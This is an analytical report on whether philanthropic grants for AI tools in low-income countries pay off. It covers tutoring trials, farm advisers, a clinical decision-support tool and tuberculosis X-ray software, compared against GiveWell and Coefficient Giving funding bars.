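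*Pezego-HITL* (2026) reports a survey of 36 farmers in Ghana, who trusted an AI diagnosis much more when they knew a government farm adviser had checked it. Most also thought the tool had saved most of their crop. The paper treats this as proof of a direct benefit to livelihoods, but farmers cannot know what they would have harvested without the tool. Human checking also limits how much of advisers' time the tool can save, and a shortage of advisers is one reason to use AI.

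None of these studies compares users' harvests or incomes with those of similar farmers who lacked the tool. The Agency Fund set out with OpenAI and the Center for Global Development to learn whether generative AI can improve welfare where people need it most, and it says it has not "quite answered that question yet". One grantee, Precision Development, is comparing AI-written messages for coffee growers with messages from human experts. It will measure engagement, understanding and how farmers manage their fields. Field management is a more direct indicator of harvests than satisfaction is.

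### Gemini in Sierra Leone's maths lessons

Researchers have tested education tools more thoroughly. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and the education organisation Fab AI, reports results from the most recent of the West African trials, which took place in 12 secondary schools in Sierra Leone from October to December 2025. The trial tested Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot that asks questions and gives hints instead of just giving answers.

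The trial enrolled 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms. The researchers randomly chose half of the classrooms within each school and year group to use Gemini in two of their four weekly maths lessons for eight weeks. In these lessons, the teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked through it in pairs with Gemini, and the class then discussed what it had learned. One pupil in each pair typed while the other took notes.

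Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other classrooms, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.49. The benefit is probably real, but it could be very small or nearly twice the best estimate.

Pupils who were already good at maths gained most. If gains rose in a straight line with prior ability, a pupil one standard deviation below average gained about 0.06, while a pupil equally far above average gained about 0.45. Google and Fab AI suspect that weak reading, unfamiliarity with computers and low motivation held some pupils back, and do not expect a better model alone to solve this.

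The researchers also reported that about 69% of pupils spent at least 12 hours with Gemini. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) contrasts this with the 5% typical of voluntary educational software, but the comparison isn't fair because teachers scheduled the Gemini sessions during ordinary lessons. Each school also had a monitor who charged the devices and fixed technical problems. An education ministry that introduced Gemini without this help might see much less use.

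Google was testing its own product in a trial that its charitable arm and the Gates Foundation helped fund. To limit bias, the researchers published their analysis plan in advance and hired an outside firm to write and score the tests without knowing which pupils had used Gemini.

### After-school English in Nigeria and maths by phone in Ghana

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) tested a World Bank programme in Benin City, Nigeria. Pupils aged about 15 could attend twelve 90-minute English sessions after school over six weeks in 2024. They worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, which then used GPT-4, while a teacher supplied the opening prompt and kept them on task.

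A lottery decided which of the pupils who wanted to join got a place. Those who won scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than those who lost, and 0.21 higher on the school's end-of-year exam, which covered much more material. The paper's headline figure of 0.31 is less useful because it comes from a test that also included questions about AI and digital skills.

Of the pupils who won a place, 64% took the final test, compared with 50% of those who lost. If the programme made keen pupils more likely to turn up for the test, the measured effect would be too high. De Simone and colleagues still found a benefit under assumptions deliberately unfavourable to the programme. But the headline effect depends heavily on one large school, and falls from 0.31 to 0.16 without it.

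The programme cost about $48 per pupil, including the one-off cost of developing the lessons, and adding another pupil would cost about $9. The schools already had computer labs, and a school without one would have to spend far more.

Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp, needs only a basic phone and a slow mobile connection. It takes pupils through more than 500 short lessons. When a pupil gives a wrong answer, it offers a hint and then a worked solution. Language models help it interpret what pupils type, but the lessons follow a fixed curriculum.

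*Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomly assigned 11 schools in Ghana to use Rori or carry on as usual. Pupils in five schools used it for an hour a week during study periods. Over about seven months in 2023, their scores on a 35-question test rose by 5.1 points, compared with 2.1 in the other six schools, an effect of 0.36 standard deviations. Henkel and colleagues think the cost could fall to about $5 per pupil a year.

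The result is less certain than it looks because the researchers randomised schools but analysed the 477 pupils as if each had been assigned separately. Pupils in the same school share teachers and many other influences, so one unusually good school among the five could account for a lot of the difference. In addition, a quarter of the pupils who took the first test missed the second. All the schools belonged to Rising Academies, the network that built Rori.

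J-PAL's *AI, implementation and academic outcomes in low-resource settings* describes plans for a pilot in 24 schools, including government schools and private schools outside the network. Researchers have since proposed a full-scale trial, which would provide much better evidence of whether Rori works in ordinary schools.

### What the gains mean for a child

In a class of 30, an effect of 0.26 standard deviations would move a pupil from 15th place to about 12th, if nobody else improves. In Ghana, pupils with Rori improved on average by three more correct answers out of 35 than pupils without it. These gains are useful but not transformative.

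The same results sound far more impressive when converted into years of schooling. Google and Fab AI equate the gain in Sierra Leone with 1.2 to 1.7 years of progress. *Five recent AI tutoring studies* explains that such figures rest on an estimate that pupils in poorer countries improve by only 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations in a school year. Dividing the gain of 0.26 standard deviations by those numbers gives 1.2 to 1.7. The result is high largely because pupils in these countries usually learn so little in a year, and it does not mean that the pupils covered more than a year of maths in eight weeks.

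A more helpful comparison is with other education programmes. De Simone and colleagues cite a review in which the median randomised trial in low- and middle-income countries raised test scores by 0.10 standard deviations. The gains were larger in all three West African trials. But effects usually shrink as programmes grow, so a national scheme would probably achieve less than a closely supported pilot.

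The gains may also shrink with time, because pupils forget what they have recently practised and classmates may learn the same material later in the year. A test written around the programme's lessons can make progress look broader than it is. This problem is less serious in Nigeria, where the gain on the wider school exam was nearly as large, and in Sierra Leone, where half of the questions covered other material.

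The value of the Nigerian programme to a funder depends heavily on how long the gains last. De Simone and colleagues estimate that it was worth 0.3 years of high-quality schooling per pupil if its effects last one year, and 0.9 years if they last for the three remaining years of school. They also estimate lifetime benefits of at least $161 for each dollar spent, but this assumes that a few weeks of English lessons raise wages by 14% throughout a 40-year career, and nobody has followed the pupils long enough to check.

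Longer programmes could produce larger gains, but probably not in proportion. De Simone and colleagues calculate that a full school year of sessions might raise scores by 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations if every session helped as much as those in the pilot. Even the lower figure would move an average pupil to about the 88th percentile. *One Click Away* reports a two-year trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the education nonprofit Khan Academy, in 18 Tennessee schools. The trial found gains of only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year.

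### When a chatbot does the thinking

Pupils can also learn less with AI. In a Turkish school trial by Bastani and colleagues (2024), summarised by De Simone and colleagues, pupils had four maths sessions with a chatbot. The chatbot helped during the sessions, but pupils who used a version without safeguards for learning did worse in a later exam without it. They seem to have used it to get answers without practising the steps. A version with instructions designed to protect learning had better results.

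This is a reason to test pupils without the tool. A funder who looked only at the Turkish pupils' results while they were using the unguarded chatbot would have thought it was a success.

The newest large trial supports the view that design matters. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), published in November, covers 7,200 students over three semesters. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, and their students did better in supervised, in-person exams. University students are very different from 13-year-olds in Sierra Leone, but both trials put teachers in charge of how the AI was used.

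In Sierra Leone, Gemini gave a direct solution in only about 2% of its messages, and pupils focused on getting answers in 5% of conversations. However, the researchers had limited pupils' accounts to Guided Learning. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot on a phone at home can simply ask for the answer.

### How much does the AI add?

Most of these trials tested a package that included more than AI:

| Place | Effect (standard deviations) | What pupils got besides AI |
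|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 0.26 | Devices, work in pairs and structured lessons, but no extra lesson time |
| Nigeria | 0.24 in English | Up to 18 extra hours of English, computers and a supervising teacher |
| Ghana | 0.36 | An extra hour of maths practice a week and use of a phone |
| Tennessee | 0.06–0.08 a year | Khan Academy's maths exercises, during existing remedial sessions |

The Nigerian trial is the hardest to interpret because the comparison group got no extra lessons. De Simone and colleagues doubt that the extra time explains the result, since human tutoring usually has little effect unless groups are very small. They may be right, but this cannot be confirmed from their trial. They suggest adding a group that teachers tutor without technology.

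Another reason for caution is that older software can work as well as the AI tools. De Simone and colleagues cite an after-school programme in India that adjusted exercises to each pupil's level without a modern language model. It raised maths scores by 0.37 standard deviations in four and a half months, more than any of the AI programmes in the table. In Tennessee, the gains with Khanmigo were similar to those from Khan Academy practice, so the chatbot may have added little to the exercises.

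A British trial comes closer to isolating the effect of the AI. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google and the maths platform Eedi, compares pupils who got chat-based help from Google's LearnLM model with pupils who got it from human tutors. Those with LearnLM solved 66% of new problems on later topics, compared with 61% for those with human tutors alone. The trial had only 165 pupils, so it is stronger evidence that AI can match human tutors in a chat than that it can outperform them. Matching them would still be valuable in a country with few tutors.

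A funder needs to know which part of the package works, though a school may not. If most of the benefit comes from regular practice, cheaper software might do as well, and a stronger AI model might add little.

### Test scores come sooner than harvests

The evidence for education tools is stronger than the evidence for farm advisers, partly because pupils are easier to study. Researchers can assign classrooms at random and measure progress with a maths test after eight weeks. Finding out whether patients at Penda's clinics had recovered took far more work, and the answer was still uncertain.

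Repeat trials are also under way in education. *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (Valdes Aspillaga, 2025) registered a trial of Guided Learning in India with about 4,150 pupils, more than twice as many as in Sierra Leone. Lessons were due to end in February 2026. Google's *Powering India’s Next Generation with the Science of Learning* reports that pupils were trying to understand the material in nearly three-quarters of conversations. Their test scores would be much more informative, and disappointing ones would considerably weaken the case from Sierra Leone.

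Some education tools are spreading before anyone has published such results. The Agency Fund reports that Youth Impact, a nonprofit, already reaches 75,000 children in the Indian state of Karnataka with phone tutoring that uses AI to assess their maths, and plans to reach more than a million this year. The AI saves teachers time, but speech recognition still works poorly on children's voices.

Farm trials take longer because there may be only one or two harvests a year. A flood can also hide the effect of good advice, as it did in Telangana. Neighbours share what they learn, so researchers may need to randomise whole villages. But a tool with a million installs has more than enough users for a trial. The nonprofit One Acre Fund is testing an AI farm adviser in Rwanda, mainly to see whether farmers adopt it and find it easy to use. Weighing the crops of farmers with and without the adviser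 would cost more but would show whether the advice is worth paying for.

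## If transformative AI arrives late, do these grants match proven programmes?

If transformative AI arrives late, an AI tool has decades to repay its set-up cost, but the same money could buy bed nets or vaccines during that time. Software that reads tuberculosis X-rays may come fairly close to matching their cost-effectiveness. Some tutoring programmes could too, if pupils keep what they learn. Nobody has yet measured enough to say the same of AI Consult or the farm advisers.

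### The standard to beat

GiveWell and Coefficient Giving each set a funding bar, the lowest estimated good per dollar at which they will make a grant.

GiveWell (2026) compares the good every programme does per dollar with that of giving cash to someone living on $2.15 a day, in 2017 prices adjusted for local purchasing power. It counts doubling that person's consumption for a year as one unit of value, and estimates that a dollar of cash buys about 0.003 units, so one unit costs roughly $330. A programme rated "6x" does six times as much good per dollar as cash, so a unit costs about $55.

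GiveWell lowered its funding bar from 8x to 6x earlier in 2026. It aims to fund everything it finds above the bar, so it can lower the bar when it expects more money. The change may lead to about $90 million in extra grants this year, according to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026).

The benchmark leaves out any effect of cash on health or on the rest of the village. GiveWell estimated that the actual programme run by GiveDirectly, a charity that hands out cash, is three to four times as cost-effective as the benchmark. A grant at the 6x bar is therefore only one and a half to two times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly's programme.

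Coefficient Giving uses a different unit, the good done by giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. It values a year of healthy life at 100,000 of these units. In July 2026 it lowered its funding bar from about 2,000 units per dollar to about 1,000, which doubled the most it will pay for a year of healthy life from $50 to $100.

Coefficient Giving estimates that its 1,000x equals about 4.5x on GiveWell's scale. At that rate, GiveWell's bar of 6x is about $75 per healthy year. The conversion is rough because it includes what Coefficient Giving calls a "fudge factor" for differences in the two organisations' judgement. When both assessed a sample of Coefficient Giving's grants in 2025, their estimates differed by a factor of about three.

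Bed nets exceed both bars. *Copenhagen Consensus Center's best investment papers for the sustainable development goals*, an older analysis, averaged GiveWell's estimates for the Against Malaria Foundation's nets across eight countries and got 14.8 times the value of cash. That would mean spending about $30 per healthy year, though an additional net may do less good than the average one.

GiveWell warns readers not to take its estimates literally. In its *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), GiveWell researcher Alex Cohen calls them "pretty noisy" after a review found that one grant had done about twice as much good per dollar as expected. A tool that costs $120 per healthy year gained is therefore not clearly worse than one that costs $90, but a tool that costs $1,000 almost certainly is worse.

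### A calculation for AI Consult

The Penda trial's best estimate was that the model avoided five treatment failures per 1,000 patients. Running it for that many patients cost $40, at $0.04 each, or $8 for each failure avoided. This can't be compared directly with $100 for a year of healthy life, because avoiding a treatment failure is a different outcome from gaining a healthy year. The $8 figure also assumes that the model reduced treatment failures, which it may not have done.

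At the favourable end of the trial's range, with 13 fewer failures, the model would cost about $3 per failure avoided. At the other end, with one more failure, the clinics would pay for the model and care would be slightly worse.

A treatment failure can be as mild as a cough that brings the patient back or as serious as a death. Agweyu and colleagues recorded 27 hospital admissions and six deaths during the study. The table assumes five fewer failures per 1,000 visits and a threshold of $100 per healthy year, and its assumptions about severity are invented.

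| What an average avoided failure would have cost the patient | Healthy years gained per 1,000 visits | Most a funder should pay per visit |
|---|---|---|
| One week at half of full health | 0.05 | $0.005 |
| One month of healthy life | 0.4 | $0.04 |
| Death in one case out of 100, losing 50 healthy years | 2.5 | $0.25 |

If each avoided failure would have meant one bad week, AI Consult misses the cost-effectiveness bar even when the model's running cost is the only expense counted. If each would have meant losing a month of healthy life, the tool just meets the bar, with nothing left for other expenses. If one in 100 would have been a death, a funder could pay six times the running cost and still meet the bar, but all of the value would come from that one patient. The trial was much too small to show whether the tool prevents deaths.

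The other expenses could easily exceed $0.04. Penda also has to pay for its records system, software development, training, coaching and any extra time officers spend on visits. If an officer costs $5 an hour (another invented figure), one extra minute per visit costs $0.08, twice as much as the model.

The tool may also save money. Antibiotic spending fell by about $0.15 per patient, nearly four times the cost of running the model. But Agweyu and colleagues had not planned that comparison before the trial, and the true saving could be as low as $0.04. They call the result a positive signal and caution that the full cost of owning the tool may change it.

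### What a comparison with bed nets would take

GiveWell can connect money spent on nets to lives saved. For example, Coefficient Giving paid for part of the delivery of nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo with a $22 million grant. GiveWell believes that these nets mostly reach people who would otherwise lack them, that malaria is a major cause of child deaths there, and that nets reduce those deaths. To make a similar case for AI Consult, researchers would have to measure:

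- deaths, hospital admissions and lasting illness with and without the tool, which would take more than 100,000 patients and longer than 14 days
- how much milder illnesses reduce patients' health, perhaps through the standard quality-of-life questionnaires that health economists already use
- the full cost per visit in the kind of clinic that the grant would support
- whether health workers still act on the alerts after the researchers have left.

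GiveWell would probably then reduce the estimated benefit. Trials of vitamin A supplements found 19% fewer deaths among young children on average, but GiveWell assumes a reduction of only 1–11% in the places it models today. It still rates its latest vitamin A grant at 25 times its benchmark. A programme rated that highly can stay above the benchmark after a large discount, but AI Consult's result is consistent with no benefit even before any discount.

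### Tuberculosis software

Economists have published more cost-effectiveness estimates for tuberculosis software than for most AI tools. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of computer aided detection for tuberculosis in Ghana* (Adusi-Poku, Idan and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the most favourable, based on data from 701 patients with symptoms at 23 health facilities. Currently, a person reads each X-ray and decides who needs a molecular test, which costs $43.90. The software reads an X-ray for $5.71.

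At the threshold Adusi-Poku and colleagues preferred, the AI approach cost $23,449 for all 701 patients, compared with $33,239 for current practice, and gained about ten years of healthy life. A tool that saves money and improves health would pass any funding bar.

But the saving is doubtful. The published totals add up only if each X-ray costs $20.49 under current practice and nothing under the AI approach, although the software needs an X-ray too. If X-rays cost the full price under both, the AI approach would cost about $4,600 more than current practice, or roughly $450 per healthy year gained. Some of the $20.49 may be the human reader's fee, which the software would save, so the true result is probably between a saving and that extra cost.

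The health gain also depends on an assumption. Adusi-Poku and colleagues multiplied each missed patient's health loss by five to allow for the harm of going untreated, but they did not follow patients to measure that harm.

Even at $450, the software would count as good value under the study's threshold of $1,103 per healthy year, which is half of Ghana's GDP per person. A Ghanaian health ministry may be right to use that threshold for its own budget, but a donor who can spend in any country has cheaper ways to save lives. The study's threshold is 11 times Coefficient Giving's bar, so funders should check what threshold a study uses before relying on its claim that a tool is "cost-effective".

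*Resources to implement general population mobile chest x-ray screening for tuberculosis* (Johnson, Isooba and colleagues, 2026) reports the full cost of taking AI-read X-rays to the public in Uganda. Teams screened about 90,000 people at $4.41 each, including staff, equipment and transport. Only 511 had a positive molecular test, so each positive result cost $1,299 once the molecular tests are included. To meet a bar of $100 per healthy year, finding each of these people would have to gain 13 healthy years, before counting the cost of treatment. That seems possible if many would otherwise have died or infected others, but the study did not measure this.

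These costs depend heavily on where and how screening is done. Johnson and colleagues found that screening more people each day greatly reduced the cost per positive result, because the team and its X-ray machine cost about the same per day however many people they screen. Screening where tuberculosis is more common would also reduce this cost.

*Artificial intelligence-assisted chest X-ray for tuberculosis case finding* cites an analysis from the Philippines in which screening cost roughly $750 per healthy year gained with AI and $830 with human readers. AI cut the cost by about 9%, but the programme was still far too expensive to meet Coefficient Giving's bar. The same review cites an Indian assessment in which AI found more cases and saved money.

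In Nigeria, AI-read X-rays found more tuberculosis cases at a lower cost per case than asking people about symptoms, according to *Implementation costs and cost-effectiveness of ultraportable chest X-ray with artificial intelligence*. For Viet Nam, *Potential impact, costs, and benefits of population-wide screening interventions for tuberculosis* estimates that X-rays followed by molecular tests cost $225 per healthy year gained (range $85 to $520). This estimate is for mass screening rather than AI specifically, but it suggests that a well-designed programme could come close to the cost-effectiveness of proven programmes.

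### Why some health tools do much better than others

Rethink Priorities' *AI for Health* lists 258 organisations and roughly models the cost-effectiveness of a selection of them. The estimates differed by a factor of more than 1,000, so if the best tool could gain a healthy year of life for $50, the worst would need over $50,000. Rethink Priorities did not publish figures for individual tools because small changes in its assumptions could alter them considerably.

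Much of the value in these models came from treating more patients, and less from making better decisions about each one. This favours X-ray software in places with few radiologists. It is less encouraging for AI Consult, which did not shorten visits. But Rethink Priorities thought tools that help health workers send the right patients to hospital could still save many lives in poor areas.

The RxScanner, a handheld device from the Nigerian-founded company RxAll, shows why the number of tests matters. It uses AI to check whether medicines are fake or too weak. It costs $6,000, plus $300 a month for access to its data, so five years of use costs $24,000. To meet the $100 bar, it would have to add 240 healthy years of life in that time. That is more likely at a busy warehouse than in a small pharmacy that tests a few packs a day.

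Apps that encourage patients to take medicines or change their habits looked weak because they cost a lot per user and their modest effects tended to fade. Rethink Priorities also found that few tools using the newest AI had strong evidence behind them, and that most of the tools with better evidence used older methods.

### Tutoring and farm advice

For education and farming, GiveWell's unit is more useful than years of healthy life, because the main benefit is higher income. If equal percentage rises in consumption are equally valuable, doubling one person's consumption for a year is worth about as much as raising 70 people's consumption by 1% for the same period. To meet the 6x bar, each dollar has to raise one person's consumption by 1% for about 15 months.

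Rori, the WhatsApp maths tutor in Ghana, might cost $5 per pupil a year. To meet the bar, it would have to raise each pupil's income by 1% for about six years of adult life. The Nigerian after-school programme cost $48 per pupil, so it would have to raise income by about 1.5% throughout a 40-year career. Discounting future income at 4% a year would more than double the required rise, to nearly 4%. That is still only about a quarter of the 14% wage gain the World Bank researchers assumed.

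Both programmes could therefore meet GiveWell's bar if pupils keep even part of what they learn and employers pay for it. Late arrival of transformative AI would help, because today's pupils could use their skills for most of a career, but nobody has tracked these pupils into employment.

Farm messages need a smaller effect to match proven programmes because they are so cheap. If a monsoon forecast costs $1 per farmer each year, it would have to raise one person's consumption by about 1.25% for that year. Text messages would meet that threshold if they worked a fifth as well as the forecast in the Telangana trial, which seemed to raise food consumption by 7%. The messages tested in Maharashtra changed nothing, so a funder should find out whether farmers act on the texts before relying on their low price. Chat advisers have no measured gain in harvests or income to put into the calculation.

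### Why good pilots often fail to spread

A tool that works in a trial may never reach most of the people it could help. Rethink Priorities traced a typical tool through eight stages, from choosing a problem to funding the tool permanently. Most of the 60 barriers it listed were general development problems, and six were specific to AI.

Problems with the AI itself, such as missing local data, mostly come early. By the time a tool is ready for a whole country, the remaining problems are mainly budgets, politics and staff. A pilot can succeed without facing these because the project pays the staff and chooses clinics or schools with helpful managers. For example, Rising Academies got Rori into some government schools in southern Ghana through a professor who already knew them. A national programme could not depend on one person's contacts.

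Infrastructure that is affordable for a pilot can also be too expensive to provide nationwide. Rethink Priorities estimates that satellite internet for every community health worker in Nigeria would cost about $130 million a year. That is about a quarter of what the Gates Foundation plans to spend annually on AI worldwide.

Rethink Priorities' breakdown of the barriers is only a rough guide. It draws on 13 interviews, a short literature search and the researchers' own ideas. Many interviewees had successfully launched a tool, so the breakdown may leave out problems that end projects early. The researchers also came to doubt whether their categories were useful, since a general problem can still have a solution that involves AI.

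Rethink Priorities considered 23 remedies for four of the most serious barriers and judged eight "likely promising". It favoured better local data, small servers that run AI offline, and help for countries that want to write rules for health AI. It was sceptical of general advice for officials, partly because a study showed that nobody had ever downloaded 31% of the World Bank's policy reports.

Three researchers made these judgements. Each decided whether a remedy was promising and gave a range for their confidence. The one who had studied the barrier most closely counted for half of the result, and the other two for a quarter each. They combined their views as odds. If the lead researcher put the chance at 80% and the others at 60%, the odds would be 4, 1.5 and 1.5, and the combined odds would be:

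4^0.5 × 1.5^0.25 × 1.5^0.25 ≈ 2.45

This is a probability of about 71%. The researchers repeated the calculation 5,000 times with values drawn from their ranges, and called a remedy "likely promising" if the results were mostly or entirely above 50%.

The label therefore means that three informed people thought a remedy was probably worth pursuing. They did not estimate its cost per year of healthy life gained, so a funder cannot compare it with bed nets. They also didn't interview any policymakers, so their views on regulation and government are less reliable.

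### Can early grants pay off later?

Supporters of these grants can reply that current cost-effectiveness is the wrong test. Funders may learn what works from early grants, and AI tools may become cheaper and better. This argument is stronger if transformative AI arrives late, because funders would have decades to use what they learned.

The Gates Foundation, Wellcome and the Novo Nordisk Foundation have a joint $60 million fund for this kind of learning. According to ICTworks, a website about technology in international development, it offers up to $1 million for studies of tools in early use and up to $3 million for those ready to expand. The larger studies last one to two years and measure effects on health. J-PAL's *Evidence for AI in Health* says such studies are needed because most investment in developing and testing these tools happens in rich countries, so they often reach poorer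 ones late and without local evidence.

At $100 per healthy year, $60 million could instead buy 600,000 years of healthy life. The fund would match that if its findings led funders to move $120 million of later spending from tools that cost $200 per healthy year to programmes that cost $100. This is plausible, since $120 million is less than a third of what the Gates Foundation has set aside for health in its AI pledge. But funders would have to act on disappointing results, including those for tools they have already backed.

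Some knowledge goes out of date quickly. Jacaranda Health, which answers mothers' questions by text message in Kenya, spent about $50,000 learning to adapt a language model and then about $3,000 on each new language. Its technology director, Jay Patel, told Rethink Priorities that if he were starting today, he would concentrate on safety checks and local adaptation rather than train his own model, because the leading models now handle languages such as Swahili well. Lessons about how health workers and patients use a tool will probably last longer than lessons about a particular model.

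Falling AI prices will reduce only part of what these programmes cost. If AI Consult's model became free, Penda would save $40 per 1,000 visits but still pay for everything else. *Can we optimise the TB response amid funding constraints* gives a cost as low as $0.25 per X-ray for AI screening in busy places, compared with $5.71 in the Ghanaian study. But the tuberculosis programme would still need X-ray machines, staff and molecular tests. In Uganda, the equipment and cartridge for one molecular test cost about $18.

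Prices could also rise. One developer told Rethink Priorities that the cost of hosting AI is artificially low and that model versions disappear quickly. Better models would help more than cheaper ones if they increased the benefits.

### The record of earlier digital programmes

Older digital tools often improved how people worked without spreading far. Agweyu and colleagues note that rule-based software in clinics could help staff follow guidelines, but that rigid rules, extra data entry and a poor fit with daily routines limited its effect. AI Consult avoids some of these problems because it reads ordinary notes and works while the officer types. That gives good reason to expect language models to do better in clinics than the older software did.

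Phone programmes have a mixed record. Rethink Priorities reports low uptake of services that let buyers check whether a medicine is genuine by scratching off a code and texting it. Jacaranda reaches 650,000 mothers for about $0.74 each a year. Much of that pays for text messages, a cost that a better or cheaper AI model would not remove.

Long-term funding is a harder problem, and language models do little to solve it. In *I Gave Frontier AI Models $1 Billion for Digital Health*, Vota (2026) points to DHIS2, software that many health ministries use to collect statistics. The centre that develops it introduced a voluntary annual fee in May 2026. Vota sees this as a sign that donors prefer to pay for projects in particular countries and neglect the software those projects all depend on. A reader who appears to work on DHIS2 replied that the fee gives members a say in the software's development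 and was only partly a response to a funding gap in 2025.

In 2018, donors agreed on principles that include estimating long-term running costs before investing. Yet Vota reports that five of the six largest digital health organisations do not publish what they spend on each product, so a funder cannot work out what another dollar would achieve.

These running costs are especially important if transformative AI arrives late, because someone has to keep paying them. At today's size and prices, Jacaranda's service costs about $480,000 a year, or roughly $9 million from 2027 to the end of 2045. A two-year grant would cover about a tenth of that.

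## Would companies and governments pay for these tools without philanthropy?

Even without grants, companies would probably bring general AI models to many people in poor countries, because they are already doing so. They have less reason to fit those models into public clinics, collect data in languages with few speakers or pay for independent trials. The poorest governments could afford to run some of the tools but would struggle to set them up.

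### What the grant adds

Suppose a grant pays for a health assistant that works in Swahili, and a company would have released the same assistant a year later anyway. The grant's additionality, meaning the part of the result that would not have happened without it, is one year of use, even if people use the assistant for twenty years.

This can matter more than AI timelines. The invented clinic tool from earlier cost $1 million to set up and handled 100,000 visits a year. The set-up cost per additional visit depends on when better AI replaces the tool and on who else would have paid:

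| Without the grant | Replaced after 2 years | Replaced after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays for the tool | $5.00 | $1.00 |
| A company pays a year later | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Each is equally likely | $6.67 | $1.82 |

If nobody else would pay for the tool, the grant is five times better value when transformative AI arrives late than when it arrives early. If a company would have paid a year later, late arrival doesn't increase the grant's value, and a funder who counted all ten years of use would overstate the benefit tenfold. The grant is worth more if the company would have taken three years, because it then accounts for all of the tool's use under early arrival and three of the ten years under late arrival.

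It also matters what the other payer does with the money it saves. A health ministry that had planned to buy the tool might spend the savings on medicines, so patients would still gain something. A company would probably spend them on its own business.

### Why companies might stay away

Many of the people these tools are for can't pay. An entry-level internet-connected device costs the poorest fifth of people in sub-Saharan Africa about 99% of a month's income, according to Under Development. The World Economic Forum's *How AI can help bridge healthcare gaps worldwide* (2026) argues that large companies need incentives to remove such barriers, as drug companies needed them to improve access to medicines.

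Small national markets make this worse when each country requires its own approval. If a regulator asks for a local study that costs $500,000, a developer earning $0.10 a visit after running costs would need five million visits to recover the money. That is more than 12 years of visits at a clinic network the size of Penda's. The developer might reasonably skip the country or the study.

Language is another obstacle. Elizabeth Kelly, who leads Anthropic's work on socially beneficial uses, admitted that the company's products lag in many African languages (Pollard, 2026, *Bill Gates pushes for 'smart use' of AI*). The Gates Foundation gives the example of a pregnant woman in Malawi who says that her waters have broken, which a model with poor language data could translate as having "thrown away water".

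The foundation's Zameer Brey told Exemplars in Global Health, which studies successful health programmes, that without a change the benefits might "trickle down over many, many years". Anthropic makes a similar case for its partnership with the foundation, saying it wants to extend AI's benefits where markets alone will not, according to a Quartz article quoted by the copyright blogger Currier. Both organisations have an interest in believing this, since it justifies the foundation's grants and makes Anthropic's free credits look more generous. It may still be true, but neither statement includes an estimate of how long people would otherwise wait.

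### AI use is growing without grants

Millions of people in poor countries already use general chatbots that no philanthropy paid for. Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in each period. The figures to March 2026 come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and the latest come from the Chinese news report *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (IT之家, 2026).

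| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 |
| January–March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 |
| April–June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 |

Use grew by about a quarter in both the North and the South over the period, though slightly more slowly in the South. The gap between them, which Microsoft stresses, therefore widened in percentage points. At its recent pace, the South would reach the North's current level in four to five years.

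These are rough estimates. Microsoft starts from activity on its own platforms and adjusts for differences in devices, internet access and population, so there is more room for error where few people use its products. The "Global South" is also more loosely defined than low- and middle-income countries, and its average hides large differences. South Africa's figure was 23.1% in early 2026, according to IT-Online, a South African technology site. The range is much wider for one product, Anthropic's Claude, which Under Development reports people in Singapore use about 17 times as much per head as people in India and 23 times as much as people in Nigeria.

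Much of the gap in AI use comes from internet access. About 66% of people in the South are online, compared with 90% in the North. Dividing AI use by internet access gives the share of internet users who use AI, which is roughly 23% in the South and 31% in the North. If internet access in the South rose to 90% and the same share of internet users used AI, about half of the gap would disappear. The true effect would probably be smaller, because people who are still offline tend to be poorer and less educated.

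A grant for a chat adviser may add little, because people with a phone and a connection can increasingly use a general chatbot anyway, and people who lack either can't use the funded adviser. A clinic tool avoids some of this problem. The patient doesn't need a phone, and someone has to connect the model to the clinic's records, add local guidelines and train the staff, which took several attempts at Penda. Companies are more likely to supply the model than to do this work for thousands of clinics with little money.

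The need for philanthropy also varies by language. Microsoft attributes part of Japan's rapid growth in AI use to models that became much better at Japanese, and companies had good reason to make that improvement because Japan is a rich country. Swahili has fewer paying customers, but leading models already handle it well, so new Swahili data may add little. Companies have also paid for language data. Google, for example, funds Project Vaani, which aims to record more than 150,000 hours of speech across every district in India. A grant for a language with a few hundred thousand speakers seems much less likely to duplicate a company's plans.

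In September 2026 the Gates Foundation announced a coalition of 60 partners, including Google, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, to make AI work in more languages. Pollard reports that it aims to reach more than three billion people in five years by coordinating existing efforts better. Partners could count work they had already planned, so the coalition's total will be a poor measure of how much extra work it produced.

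Mark Suzman told Pollard that the foundation would want to build these language collections "even if AI was frozen right now". He comes closest here to saying that the work doesn't depend on AI timelines. But if AI did stall, companies would also have more time to collect the data themselves, so the grants could add less than they seem to, even if they were useful.

### What governments can afford

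AI Consult's model costs about $0.04 a visit. Governments of low-income countries spend about $17 per person a year on health, according to the Center for Global Development's *New AI Philanthropy Should Fund Country Health Partnerships, Not Just Interventions*. If everyone visited a clinic twice a year, the model would cost about 0.5% of that budget. Even a very poor government could pay this if it were convinced the tool worked.

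Money for the rest of the cost is harder to find. The same post cites an estimate that essential health care costs $79 per person, more than four times what these governments spend. A minister who can't pay for enough nurses has good reason to put off buying computers and a records system.

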